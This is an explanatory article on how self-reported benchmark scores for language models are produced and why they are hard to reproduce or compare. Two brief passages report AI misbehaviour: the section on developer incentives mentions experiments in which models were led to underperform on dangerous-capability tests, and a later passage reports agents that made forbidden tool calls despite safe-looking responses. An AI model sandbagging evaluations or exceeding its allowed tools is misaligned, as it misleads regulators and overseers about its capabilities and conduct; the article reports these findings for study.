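# Self-reported machine-learning benchmark results: reproducibility, cherry-picking and hosted evaluation

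## What is a benchmark score, and who produces it?

Machine-learning researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few thousand exam questions or a few hundred programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Almost every new language model is released with a table of benchmark scores, and usually the organisation that built the model also ran the tests and chose which results to publish. Such scores are called self-reported, or first-party, results, while scores produced by anyone other than the model's developer are third-party results.

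Third-party results are uncommon in the documents that introduce new models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found third-party evaluation in 8 of them. Language models read the reports for this count, so a few entries may be wrong, though two of them working separately mostly agreed.

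Even when a self-reported score is honest, a reader who sees 82% in a table has little way of telling how the developer arrived at it, or whether the 79% in the next column came from the same method.

### From 500 questions to one number

A chemistry test might have 500 questions, each with one correct numerical answer. The questions and answers make up the test set. Developers should keep the test set out of the training data, since a model that has seen the answers may simply repeat them.

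To run the test, a developer needs an evaluation harness, the code that gives tasks to a model, collects its outputs and scores them. The harness puts the first question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to finish on a single number, and sends it to the model together with settings such as a limit on the length of the reply. It stores the model's reply, the output, in a log and goes on to the second question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls the question a "test item" and each attempt at it a "trial". It advises evaluators to record the model version, the code version and all the settings next to the logs, because the logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret later.

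The model's outputs for the 500 questions are text, so the harness has to find the answer in each one and compare it with the answer key. For open-ended questions, a second language model often does the grading. The metric is the rule that combines these results into one score. Here it is accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right.

Suppose that 410 of a model's 500 outputs match the answer key, 80 do not, and the remaining 10 hit the length limit before the model gave an answer. If the developer counts those 10 as wrong, the score is 410/500, or 82.0%. If the developer leaves them out, it is 410/490, or 83.7%. Both calculations are correct, but they follow different reporting rules. A reporting rule is the procedure that turns recorded outputs into a published score, including how failures count.

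The score also depends partly on chance, because the 500 questions are a sample of the chemistry questions that could have been asked. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) warn in *Are We Learning Yet?* that random variation on a small test set can make one method look better than another. For a score of 82% on 500 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 3.4 percentage points in either direction.

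The last step is the row in the table, "Chemistry, 82.0", which leaves out most of the detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project that brings about 100,000 published results into a common format, gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a family of mathematics benchmarks, but the claim rests on only one of them, MATH-500, scored by accuracy, in a collection that the testing company Artificial Analysis maintains. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so if the figure comes from a single pass, GPT-5 got three of them wrong.

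### Why developers test their own models

Outside testing is older than the language-model industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and, according to NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*, has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Liao and colleagues recount that benchmarks spread in machine learning in the 1980s through a series of challenges sponsored by NIST and the US defence research agency DARPA, and through a repository at the University of California, Irvine. Anyone could download a dataset from the repository, answers included, and score a model themselves.

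In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, says that statistical theory called for locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet for everyone to use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase repeated in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his account, the field broke the rules meant to make test results trustworthy and still made rapid progress, with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, at the centre from 2012. Hardt attributes this mostly to luck and doubts that the luck will hold for language models. *Quanta* describes the present situation as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

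Once anyone can download a test for free, the model's developer is the obvious party to run it. The developer has the hardware and, before release, is the only one with the model. It has probably run the test many times already, since developers use benchmarks during training to see whether a model is improving.

A model's developer also has reasons to want a high score. In research, a new method generally has to beat the best existing score to be taken seriously. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a term it takes from Hardt. Companies also use scores as advertising. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quotes Google's chief executive on a Gemini model's "score of 90.0%" on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on a Llama model that was "already around 82 MMLU". *Can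 We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the European Commission's research centre of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as a way to attract customers and investors. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

Buyers and regulators also read benchmark scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that NIST released for comment in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. It says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk", which carries extra duties. A developer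 who wants to avoid that classification would instead prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers got models to underperform on such tests while performing normally on harmless ones.

### Three ways to divide the work

The developer does not have to do everything. In practice there are three arrangements, and they differ in who carries out each step.

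| Step | Developer runs the test | Developer uploads answers | Platform runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which version of the model to test | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Prompting and running the model | Developer | Developer | Platform |
| Keeping the answer key | Often nobody: the key is public | Platform | Platform |
| Scoring the outputs | Developer | Platform | Platform |
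| Deciding whether the score appears | Developer | Depends on the platform's rules | Depends on the platform's rules |

**The developer runs the test.** The developer of the chemistry model downloads the 500 questions, runs the model on them and publishes a score of 82.0. If it publishes nothing else, an outsider can check little more than whether that score is possible. Each question is worth 0.2 points, so a single run can give 82.0 or 82.2 but not 82.3. An 82.3 would mean that the developer had averaged several runs, dropped some questions or given partial credit. If the developer also publishes the 500 outputs, anyone with the answer key can recount the 410 correct ones. To confirm that the model really produces such outputs, an outsider has to run it again, which requires the model, the harness, the settings and enough hardware. Even a successful rerun doesn't show whether the developer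 tried the 500 questions under twenty different prompts and published only the best result.

**The developer uploads answers.** A platform publishes the 500 questions and keeps the answers private. The developer runs the model on its own machines and uploads a file of 500 answers, which the platform marks. Competitions on sites such as Kaggle have long worked this way. The outsider can now rely on the marking, because the platform counted the 410 correct answers by the same rule it applied to every other entry. But the outsider cannot tell where the answers came from. The file looks the same whether one model wrote it in a single pass, five models voted on every question, or an expert corrected it by hand.

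Repeated uploads are a further worry, because a developer could in principle work out the hidden answer key by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score moves by 0.2. However, the studies that Liao and colleagues collect, which cover more than 100 Kaggle competitions and several famous public test sets, found little or no sign that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Most of that evidence concerns classification, and all of it predates models that train on much of the web.

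In hosted evaluation, the developer gives a platform the model, or access to it, and the platform runs the model and computes the score. Dynaboard, from 2021, was an early platform of this type for language tasks. A current one is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in the summer of 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers submit models, NIST tests them on data that it does not release, and a public leaderboard (a ranking of models by their scores) lists the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each. NIST's *FAQs* state that any model that fits its programming interface can enter. The programme is still very small, having begun with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, and results from one model.

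If such a platform ran the chemistry test, neither the weekend chemist nor the developer's twenty prompts would play a part in the score. An outsider would learn that the submitted model got 410 questions right under the same conditions as its rivals. But the outsider still could not repeat the test, because the questions are secret, and would have to trust the platform's work instead of the developer's.

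A platform knows what it is testing if the developer gives it a copy of the model. If the developer provides only a connection to a model on its own servers, the platform has to send the developer its questions and trust the developer about what is answering them.

As the top row of the table shows, the developer chooses what to submit in all three columns, and this is probably the most important limit on hosted evaluation. NIST says that it does not select systems and tests only those their owners submit. A developer can therefore withhold a weak model or submit only the strongest of several versions. This freedom became the subject of a dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

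### Repeatable, fair and valid

Critics and defenders of a benchmark score often talk past each other because they are asking different things about it.

A test has what researchers call construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. The model had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, and its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A neutral laboratory that ran the original test would have reported the same high accuracy. Who runs a test therefore has almost no effect on its validity, though it matters a great deal for whether anyone can repeat the score and whether the comparison is fair.

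A score is reproducible if others can obtain it again from the published description and materials. The chemistry score would be reproducible if a second laboratory used the same model, questions, prompt, settings and reporting rule and got 82.0 or very near it. Published attempts at this are scarce. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection. Those results may well be right, but there are no others to compare them with.

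Two scores can both be reproducible and still not be fairly comparable. Suppose a rival model also gets 410 of the 500 questions right and also leaves 10 unanswered, but its developer excludes the unanswered ones from the total. The table now shows 82.0 for the first model and 83.7 for the rival. Anyone can reproduce both figures, but the rival leads only because the developers calculated their scores differently. A table can easily mix scoring rules in this way when its scores come from different sources. Of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only 8 reran the competing models under one setup.

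Two models often have no reported benchmark in common. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. That is 10.3% of the more than 52,000 scores there would be if every configuration had been scored on every benchmark. Some scores are missing only because the benchmark did not exist yet when the developer reported its results, but the gaps still make it harder for a buyer to compare two particular models.

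Fairness can also require treating models differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that outputs should always be scored the same way for every model, but that whether they should be generated the same way depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a low score then reflects the prompt more than the model. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best has to adapt the prompt, the tools and the computing budget to each one, which is called elicitation. This is a reasonable aim, but it brings back the problem that some models will get more care than others, and a developer naturally takes most care over its own.

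How much this matters depends on what the reader needs from the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes a benchmark's ordering of models from the level of performance it reports. Someone choosing between two chemistry models needs only the ordering, but a regulator with an 80% threshold needs the level to be right. For image recognition, the evidence Hardt reviews in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay suggests that the ordering is more reliable than the level. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet, trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

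Hardt does not expect this stability to extend to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on, and a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". He suggests training every model on the same task-specific material just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. To do this, an evaluator needs access to the models as well as their scores.

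## Why can one model get different scores on the same benchmark?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the settings and software used to run the test. Researchers measure the effect of the test setup by keeping a model's trained parameters fixed and changing one step of the test at a time. Some changes barely affect the score, while others move it by tens of points, usually because of a fault that a careful tester would notice. Shifts of two to ten points cause more trouble because they look just like ordinary differences between models.

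### Chance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens get picked, and a number called the seed starts the random-number generator. With a different seed, the same model can give a different answer to the same question.

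Two runs of the same model can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Processors handle many requests together and add numbers in varying orders, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is picked, and that affects everything the model writes afterwards.

Run-to-run variation is easiest to see with agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They used twelve setups in total and ran each ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, one setup with the model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two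 runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Scores on individual tasks vary much more between runs than overall scores do. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. Many such flips cancel out in the overall score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, ran one model three times and found that the score on a single task moved by 5.9 points on average, while the overall scores stayed within 0.4 points of each other. The obvious remedy is to run the test several times and publish the mean, but Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers run each task once, so an improvement of two or three points may be luck.

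The program that runs the model, called an inference engine, can affect the score more than the seed does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey that ran one reasoning model under five engines on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy varied by 16.6 points, partly because the engines had different default settings.

### Prompts and worked examples

In the best-known case, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B model scored far lower on MMLU on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Engineers at Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, tested the model with three different programs. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that it scored 63.6% with the code of MMLU's creators at Berkeley, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM and 48.8% with the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

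All three programs used the same multiple-choice questions. The prompts differed by a few words, such as "Choices:" before the options, but the programs also read the model's answer in different ways:

- The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
- HELM let the model write its most probable next token and marked it wrong if this was not the correct letter.
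- EleutherAI's harness computed the probability of each full answer, the letter followed by its text, and took the highest.

The choice of program also changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about 8 points with the Berkeley code and lost to it by about 4 with EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed the harness to match the Berkeley code, so the 48.8 shows how the choice of program can affect a score but doesn't reflect how the harness works now.

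*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by the maintainers of that harness, compares two common prompt styles. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the model picks a letter. In the other, called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 2023 model Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with cloze prompts and 81.3% with letters. Falcon-7B's score instead fell from 40.2% with cloze prompts to 25.9% with letters, about what guessing would give. Picking the style that gives higher scores on average is therefore not enough to make a comparison between models fair.

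Newer models still show gaps of this kind. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that one model scored 94% on ARC-Challenge when it answered with letters and 51% with cloze prompts. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised the cloze score only to 68%.

The order of the worked examples in a prompt can also change a model's score. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% and was lowest when the examples followed their order in the source data. Results from one small model and five of the 120 possible orders are weak evidence of the typical effect, but they show that the default order isn't necessarily a safe choice.

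### Finding the answer in the output

A model can score lower when a limit on reply length cuts it off before it gives an answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with different limits. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 92.0% with 512, and its score stayed at about 93% above 1,024. A large share of replies hitting the limit is a sign that the limit is too low. That share was 59% at 256 tokens and 0.2% at 1,024. Models that reason at length before answering need a much higher limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

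Next, the harness has to extract the answer from the model's text. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved set of GSM8K outputs. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%. Taking the number after a special marker gave a lower score, 87.9%, because some replies put their final value elsewhere. A looser rule searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is". It gave 54.6%, often picking up a number from the middle of the working.

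Extraction rules can also change a ranking, because models differ in how closely they follow formatting instructions. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to label the sentiment of 100 sentences. Llama-2-13B scored 58%, far behind the other two. When the researchers extracted the labels from the same outputs, it scored 91%, while the other two scored 93% and 96% and swapped places. With only 100 sentences, none of the remaining differences was statistically significant.

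Widely used harnesses contain faults like these. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one extractor recorded the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its answer, which put the model 48 points behind its peers. In another benchmark, a placeholder in the prompt disrupted the output of four of ten models, some of which returned nothing.

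### Tools and retries

When the model is an agent, the harness also controls which tools the model can use, how much of the earlier work it receives at each step, what happens after an error and when to stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks these choices often affect scores more than the choice between leading models. In their main example, SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range across the six models.

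Newer measurements support this only in part. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, ran ten models under five harnesses each. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. In *InfoOrgBench*, however, seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task. The effect matters more when models score close together. A nine-point shift reorders a table in which the top six models are within five points of each other, but changes little if they are 27 points apart.

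Retries raise a model's score when it solves a task on some attempts but not others and the harness counts any success. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5, and only 15.5% on all five. All three numbers are correct, but the first is the most relevant to a user who will run the agent once.

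### The grader

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) made the broadest attempt so far to separate the effect of grading from the effects of earlier steps. They rescored published agent outputs and other results under different reporting rules, without running any model.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Variants of the scoring code | 0.6 points |
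| GPQA (science questions) | Variants of answer extraction | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing solutions counted as failures or left out | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
| tau-bench (customer-service tasks) | Final state of the database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Above-median result or gold medal | 20.9 points |

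Scores on the short tests at the top of the table hardly depend on the grader, because there are few reasonable ways to mark a multiple-choice answer. There are more ways to grade an agent. On tau-bench, one grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and others check whether the agent made the expected tool calls. An agent that reaches the right state through different tool calls passes the first check but fails the others. Switching between graders changed the order of leading models in 12 cases, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, swapped places.

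The largest shift, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, is between two different measures of success. 34.2% of the submissions beat the median human competitor, while 13.3% would have won a gold medal. A score can mislead readers by that much if the table doesn't label which measure it reports. BrowseComp gives a better indication of how much graders ordinarily disagree. Four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers, and in 26 cases a language-model judge got an exact match wrong.

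A grader can also be faulty for every model at once. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in the instructions, automatic checks or software environment of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The faulty version would therefore have worked nearly as well for choosing between those agents, but anyone comparing an old score with a new one would have mistaken the effect of the repairs for progress by the agents.

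### Crashed runs

Agents' runs often end without an answer because the network fails, the computer runs out of memory, or the grading model returns something unreadable. As with the unanswered questions in the chemistry test, the score then depends on the rule for reporting these runs, and the choice of rule can change the score by more than one model's lead over another.

If an agent attempts 500 tasks, solves 300 and crashes on 40, its score depends on how the tester treats the crashes. Counting them as failures gives 300/500, or 60.0%, while dropping them gives 300/460, or 65.2%. A second agent that solves 310 of the 500 without crashing scores 62.0% under both rules, so it beats the first agent only when crashes count as failures.

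Neither rule is always right. A crash should count as a failure if the agent caused it, for example by writing a program that used up all the memory, but not if the tester's network went down. Dropping crashes also inflates the agent's score when they happen mostly on hard tasks. The cleanest solution is to rerun the 40 crashed tasks, which would put the score between 60.0% and 68.0%.

The cause of a score difference can be hard to determine because the tester's own settings produce some of the crashes. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Extra resources mostly prevented spurious failures up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they helped the agents solve tasks that they could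 not solve before. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since recalibrated the benchmark's resources and given every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

A reader could correct for crashes if testers published the number. Masters and colleagues looked for it in the code of 50 well-known repositories, which included evaluation harnesses, agent benchmarks and 15 frameworks for training models. None of them showed how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped next to the headline score. The researchers sorted the code by what happens to such runs:

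- In 11 cases it silently absorbed serious failures into the score.
- In 31 it dropped failures without showing a count.
- In 9 it logged them somewhere, but not beside the score.

These add up to 51 because one repository contains two scoring programs that behave differently.

Repositories in the same group of 31 can treat crashed tasks differently. The harness for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, divides by the number of tasks that reached scoring, which corresponds to the 65.2% in the example. Aider, a coding tool, keeps crashed tasks in the total and gives them no credit, which corresponds to the 60.0%. The researchers picked the repositories by category, not at random, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. A paper could also report crashes that its code doesn't display. Still, zero out of 50 is striking because the sample includes the standard tools for several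 major benchmarks.

Reporting how many results could not be scored is not difficult. AuditKIT, an evaluation library built by Arora and colleagues, leaves these results out and publishes the count. For agents, it gives the success rate over all cases and over only those with a clear outcome.

The way missing solutions are scored can have a modest effect on real comparisons. Masters and colleagues regraded SWE-bench Verified results from two agent systems that both used GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing solutions counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were left out.

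### Averaging

The last step is to combine the results. MMLU covers 57 subjects with unequal numbers of questions. A tester can pool all the questions (a micro average) or average the scores for each subject (a macro average). If a model gets 90 of 100 law questions and 240 of 400 medicine questions right, the micro average is 330/500, or 66%, and the macro average is 75%, the mean of 90% and 60%. Biderman and colleagues regard the micro average as correct for MMLU. They say the choice moves results by several points and papers often don't report which average they used.

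Some benchmarks use hand-set category weights. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, weights its five categories at 10, 10, 10, 30 and 40%, so a model's overall score depends heavily on the last two.

### How large a lead has to be

Even with identical methods, every score has sampling error, which is the source of the 3.4-point margin on the chemistry score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 60.0% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% margin 1.96 times as large, or 4.3 points. When each task gets a single attempt, the standard error already includes the random variation in that attempt.

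When two models are compared, both scores have this error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points, so a lead must exceed about 6.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold depends strongly on the number of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the benchmark currently has 66 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at a score of 60% | Lead needed |
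|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.0 points | 16.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 6.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

By this standard, many leads in a typical release table prove little. Zhang and colleagues say that papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful. Such gains would meet the standard on MMLU but not on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where even the whole 4.9-point spread between the six models on SWE-bench Pro would be too small. The 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from a different harness would be enough.

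The thresholds are somewhat too strict, because competing models usually attempt the same tasks, and a hard task tends to be hard for both. The margin of error on the difference therefore depends on how many tasks only one model solves. Suppose that one model solves 300 of 500 tasks and another solves 285, a lead of 3.0 points. If the first solves 45 tasks that the second doesn't, and the second solves 30 that the first doesn't, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(45 + 30)/500, or 1.7 points, and the lead is within the margin of 3.4 points. If those numbers are 25 and 10 instead, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points and the same lead is significant. This calculation requires both models' results on every task, which release tables don't include.

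Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't remove score differences caused by method. If 8% of an agent's runs crash, excluding them instead of counting them as failures raises a score of 60.0% to 65.2%, whether the benchmark has 500 tasks or 50,000.

### Publishing the record behind a score

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish what their agents did along with the scores, in a package called a rollout card. A rollout is the full record of one attempt by an agent at a task. The card contains the task, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, the timing and the final status, including any crash. It also names the reporting rule behind each published score, with its version. A "drops manifest" lists the parts of the record that the rule ignored or excluded. With the card for the 500-task example, anyone could find the 40 crashes and compute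 both 60.0% and 65.2%.

To support the proposal, the researchers collected 37 cases in which two reporting conventions lead to different numbers: 22 about success rates, 9 about costs or token counts and 6 about timing. In one, two monitoring tools counted the same request to an Anthropic model as 260,421 and 130,213 tokens, because one of them counted stored text twice. The collection is weaker evidence than the regrading experiment, because by the researchers' own classification only 5 of the 37 cases rescore the same output. Four of those are about costs, and the fifth compares SWE-agent and Agentless, even though these are different systems that wrote different solutions. The list also includes the LLaMA-65B case and the prompt effect of 24.6 points. It places that effect under MMLU, but the table by Biderman and colleagues reports it for ARC-Challenge. The largest prompt effect they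 found on MMLU was 10.3 points.

Saved records also let researchers check things the original evaluation didn't measure. One public dataset recorded whether agents' written responses refused harmful requests. Masters and colleagues re-examined 4,855 responses marked as safe in that dataset and found that in 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had still made a forbidden tool call.

Others can use a saved record of a test to redo its later steps with a different extraction rule, grader, treatment of crashes or averaging method. But they have to run the model again to learn what a different prompt or set of tools would have done. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this distinction. A change in the first digit means that testers must rerun their agents, a change in the second means that they need only regrade saved results, and a change in the third means that the old scores still hold.

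Some cards would also have to leave parts out, because records can contain private or licensed material and publishing them in full would reveal the questions of a secret test. Some records are also large, such as those of 1,056 runs by teams of agents, which take up 4.25 gigabytes. The researchers made the 21 cards released so far by converting existing public data, so it is unclear how many developers would make their own. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that a card doesn't prevent selective reporting. A developer could run an agent ten times and publish a complete and accurate card for only the best run.

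## Why can outsiders rarely check or extend a published result?

To check a published score, an outsider has to rerun the test and see whether the score is roughly the same. This requires the same model version, test data, prompts, settings and harness, and enough money for the computing. Outsiders rarely have all six. They may also want to know something the original test didn't measure, such as the model's score on newer questions, which even a perfect description of that test would not provide.

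### What goes missing

The name in a results table is often too vague to identify a model. Reuel and colleagues give the example of one model listed variously as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". They also list two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. The Llama 3.2 family ranges from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

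Even the right version of a model can behave differently from one provider to another. Companies that run open-weight models for customers sometimes compress them to save memory, or limit the length of text they accept. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to record the provider. To catch a degraded copy, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published score and investigating any large discrepancy. But a tester who does this will look harder for mistakes when a score disagrees with the developer's than when it agrees, so the new score is no longer a fully independent check.

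If a model runs only on its developer's servers and the developer retires it, outsiders can no longer test it, but its old scores stay in circulation. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model, by contrast, can go on running it. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but disclosure is voluntary and so far nobody has filled it in.

Test data can change without anyone intending it. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared the results with HELM's official records, answer by answer. They could not make this comparison on one benchmark. The rerun followed the official recipe but drew different examples from the dataset, because the software that prepares the data now put the rows in a different order. On another benchmark, the official record contained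 empty replies from a model called Pythia, all scored zero, while the same model wrote actual replies in the rerun and got a few right. The researchers could find these faults because HELM publishes its outputs for each question. The final scores alone would have shown that the results differed, but not why.

Outsiders can also misread which metric a table reports. Researchers who compress models often measure the loss in quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N can be the number of either tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for the same model, Llama-2-7B, on the same dataset. Someone who found the two figures in separate papers, both labelled "perplexity", might conclude that compression had made the model much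 worse.

Finally, checking or extending a result can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their estimate excludes agents, models that reason at length, repeated runs and failed attempts, which they expect would raise the cost by orders of magnitude. An agent may call a model dozens or hundreds of times on a single task. If a task costs $3, one pass through 500 tasks costs $1,500. Ten passes, to measure how much the score varies by chance, cost $15,000, and doing the same for five rival models brings the total to $90,000.

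An outsider who can afford to rerun an agent's evaluation still needs to know what limits the developer set on the agent, since an agent with more time or more steps can often solve more tasks. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the agent results in their collection stated either the evaluation plan or these limits.

### Scoring an old model in a new way

Suppose the developer of the chemistry model published its 82.0 in 2024. By 2026 the best models get nearly all of the 500 questions right, so a university writes 200 harder ones. To see how far the field has come, it wants the 2024 model's score on the new questions. This requires backward compatibility, the ability to score an old model on a new dataset. The published 82.0 and the 500 saved outputs don't help because they cover only the old questions, so somebody has to run the old model on the new ones. If its developer has retired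 it, the university can score only models that are still available.

Forward compatibility is the ability to score an old model with a metric invented later. Suppose chemists decide to give half credit for an answer with the right number and the wrong unit. Anyone with the 500 outputs can apply the new rule without running the model again, but the new score can't be calculated from the 82.0 alone. Of the 90 questions the model failed, 10 have no answer and 80 have a wrong one. If 5 of those 80 answers have only the unit wrong, the new score is 82.5, and if 50 do, it is 87.0.

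Some new metrics can't be computed from saved outputs. If the chemists want to know how often the model changes its answer when they reword a question, they have to run it on the reworded questions. They also have to run it to find its speed and memory use, unless the developer measured them.

| What the outsider has | Recount the score | Apply a new metric | Use a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
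| The published score | No | No | No |
| The saved outputs and the answer key | Yes | Only if the metric needs nothing but the outputs | No |
| The model, the test and the harness | Yes, by running it again | Yes | Yes |

Most outsiders are in the top row of the table. A hosted platform that keeps the models it tests is in the bottom row, and it can continue testing them as long as it has the hardware.

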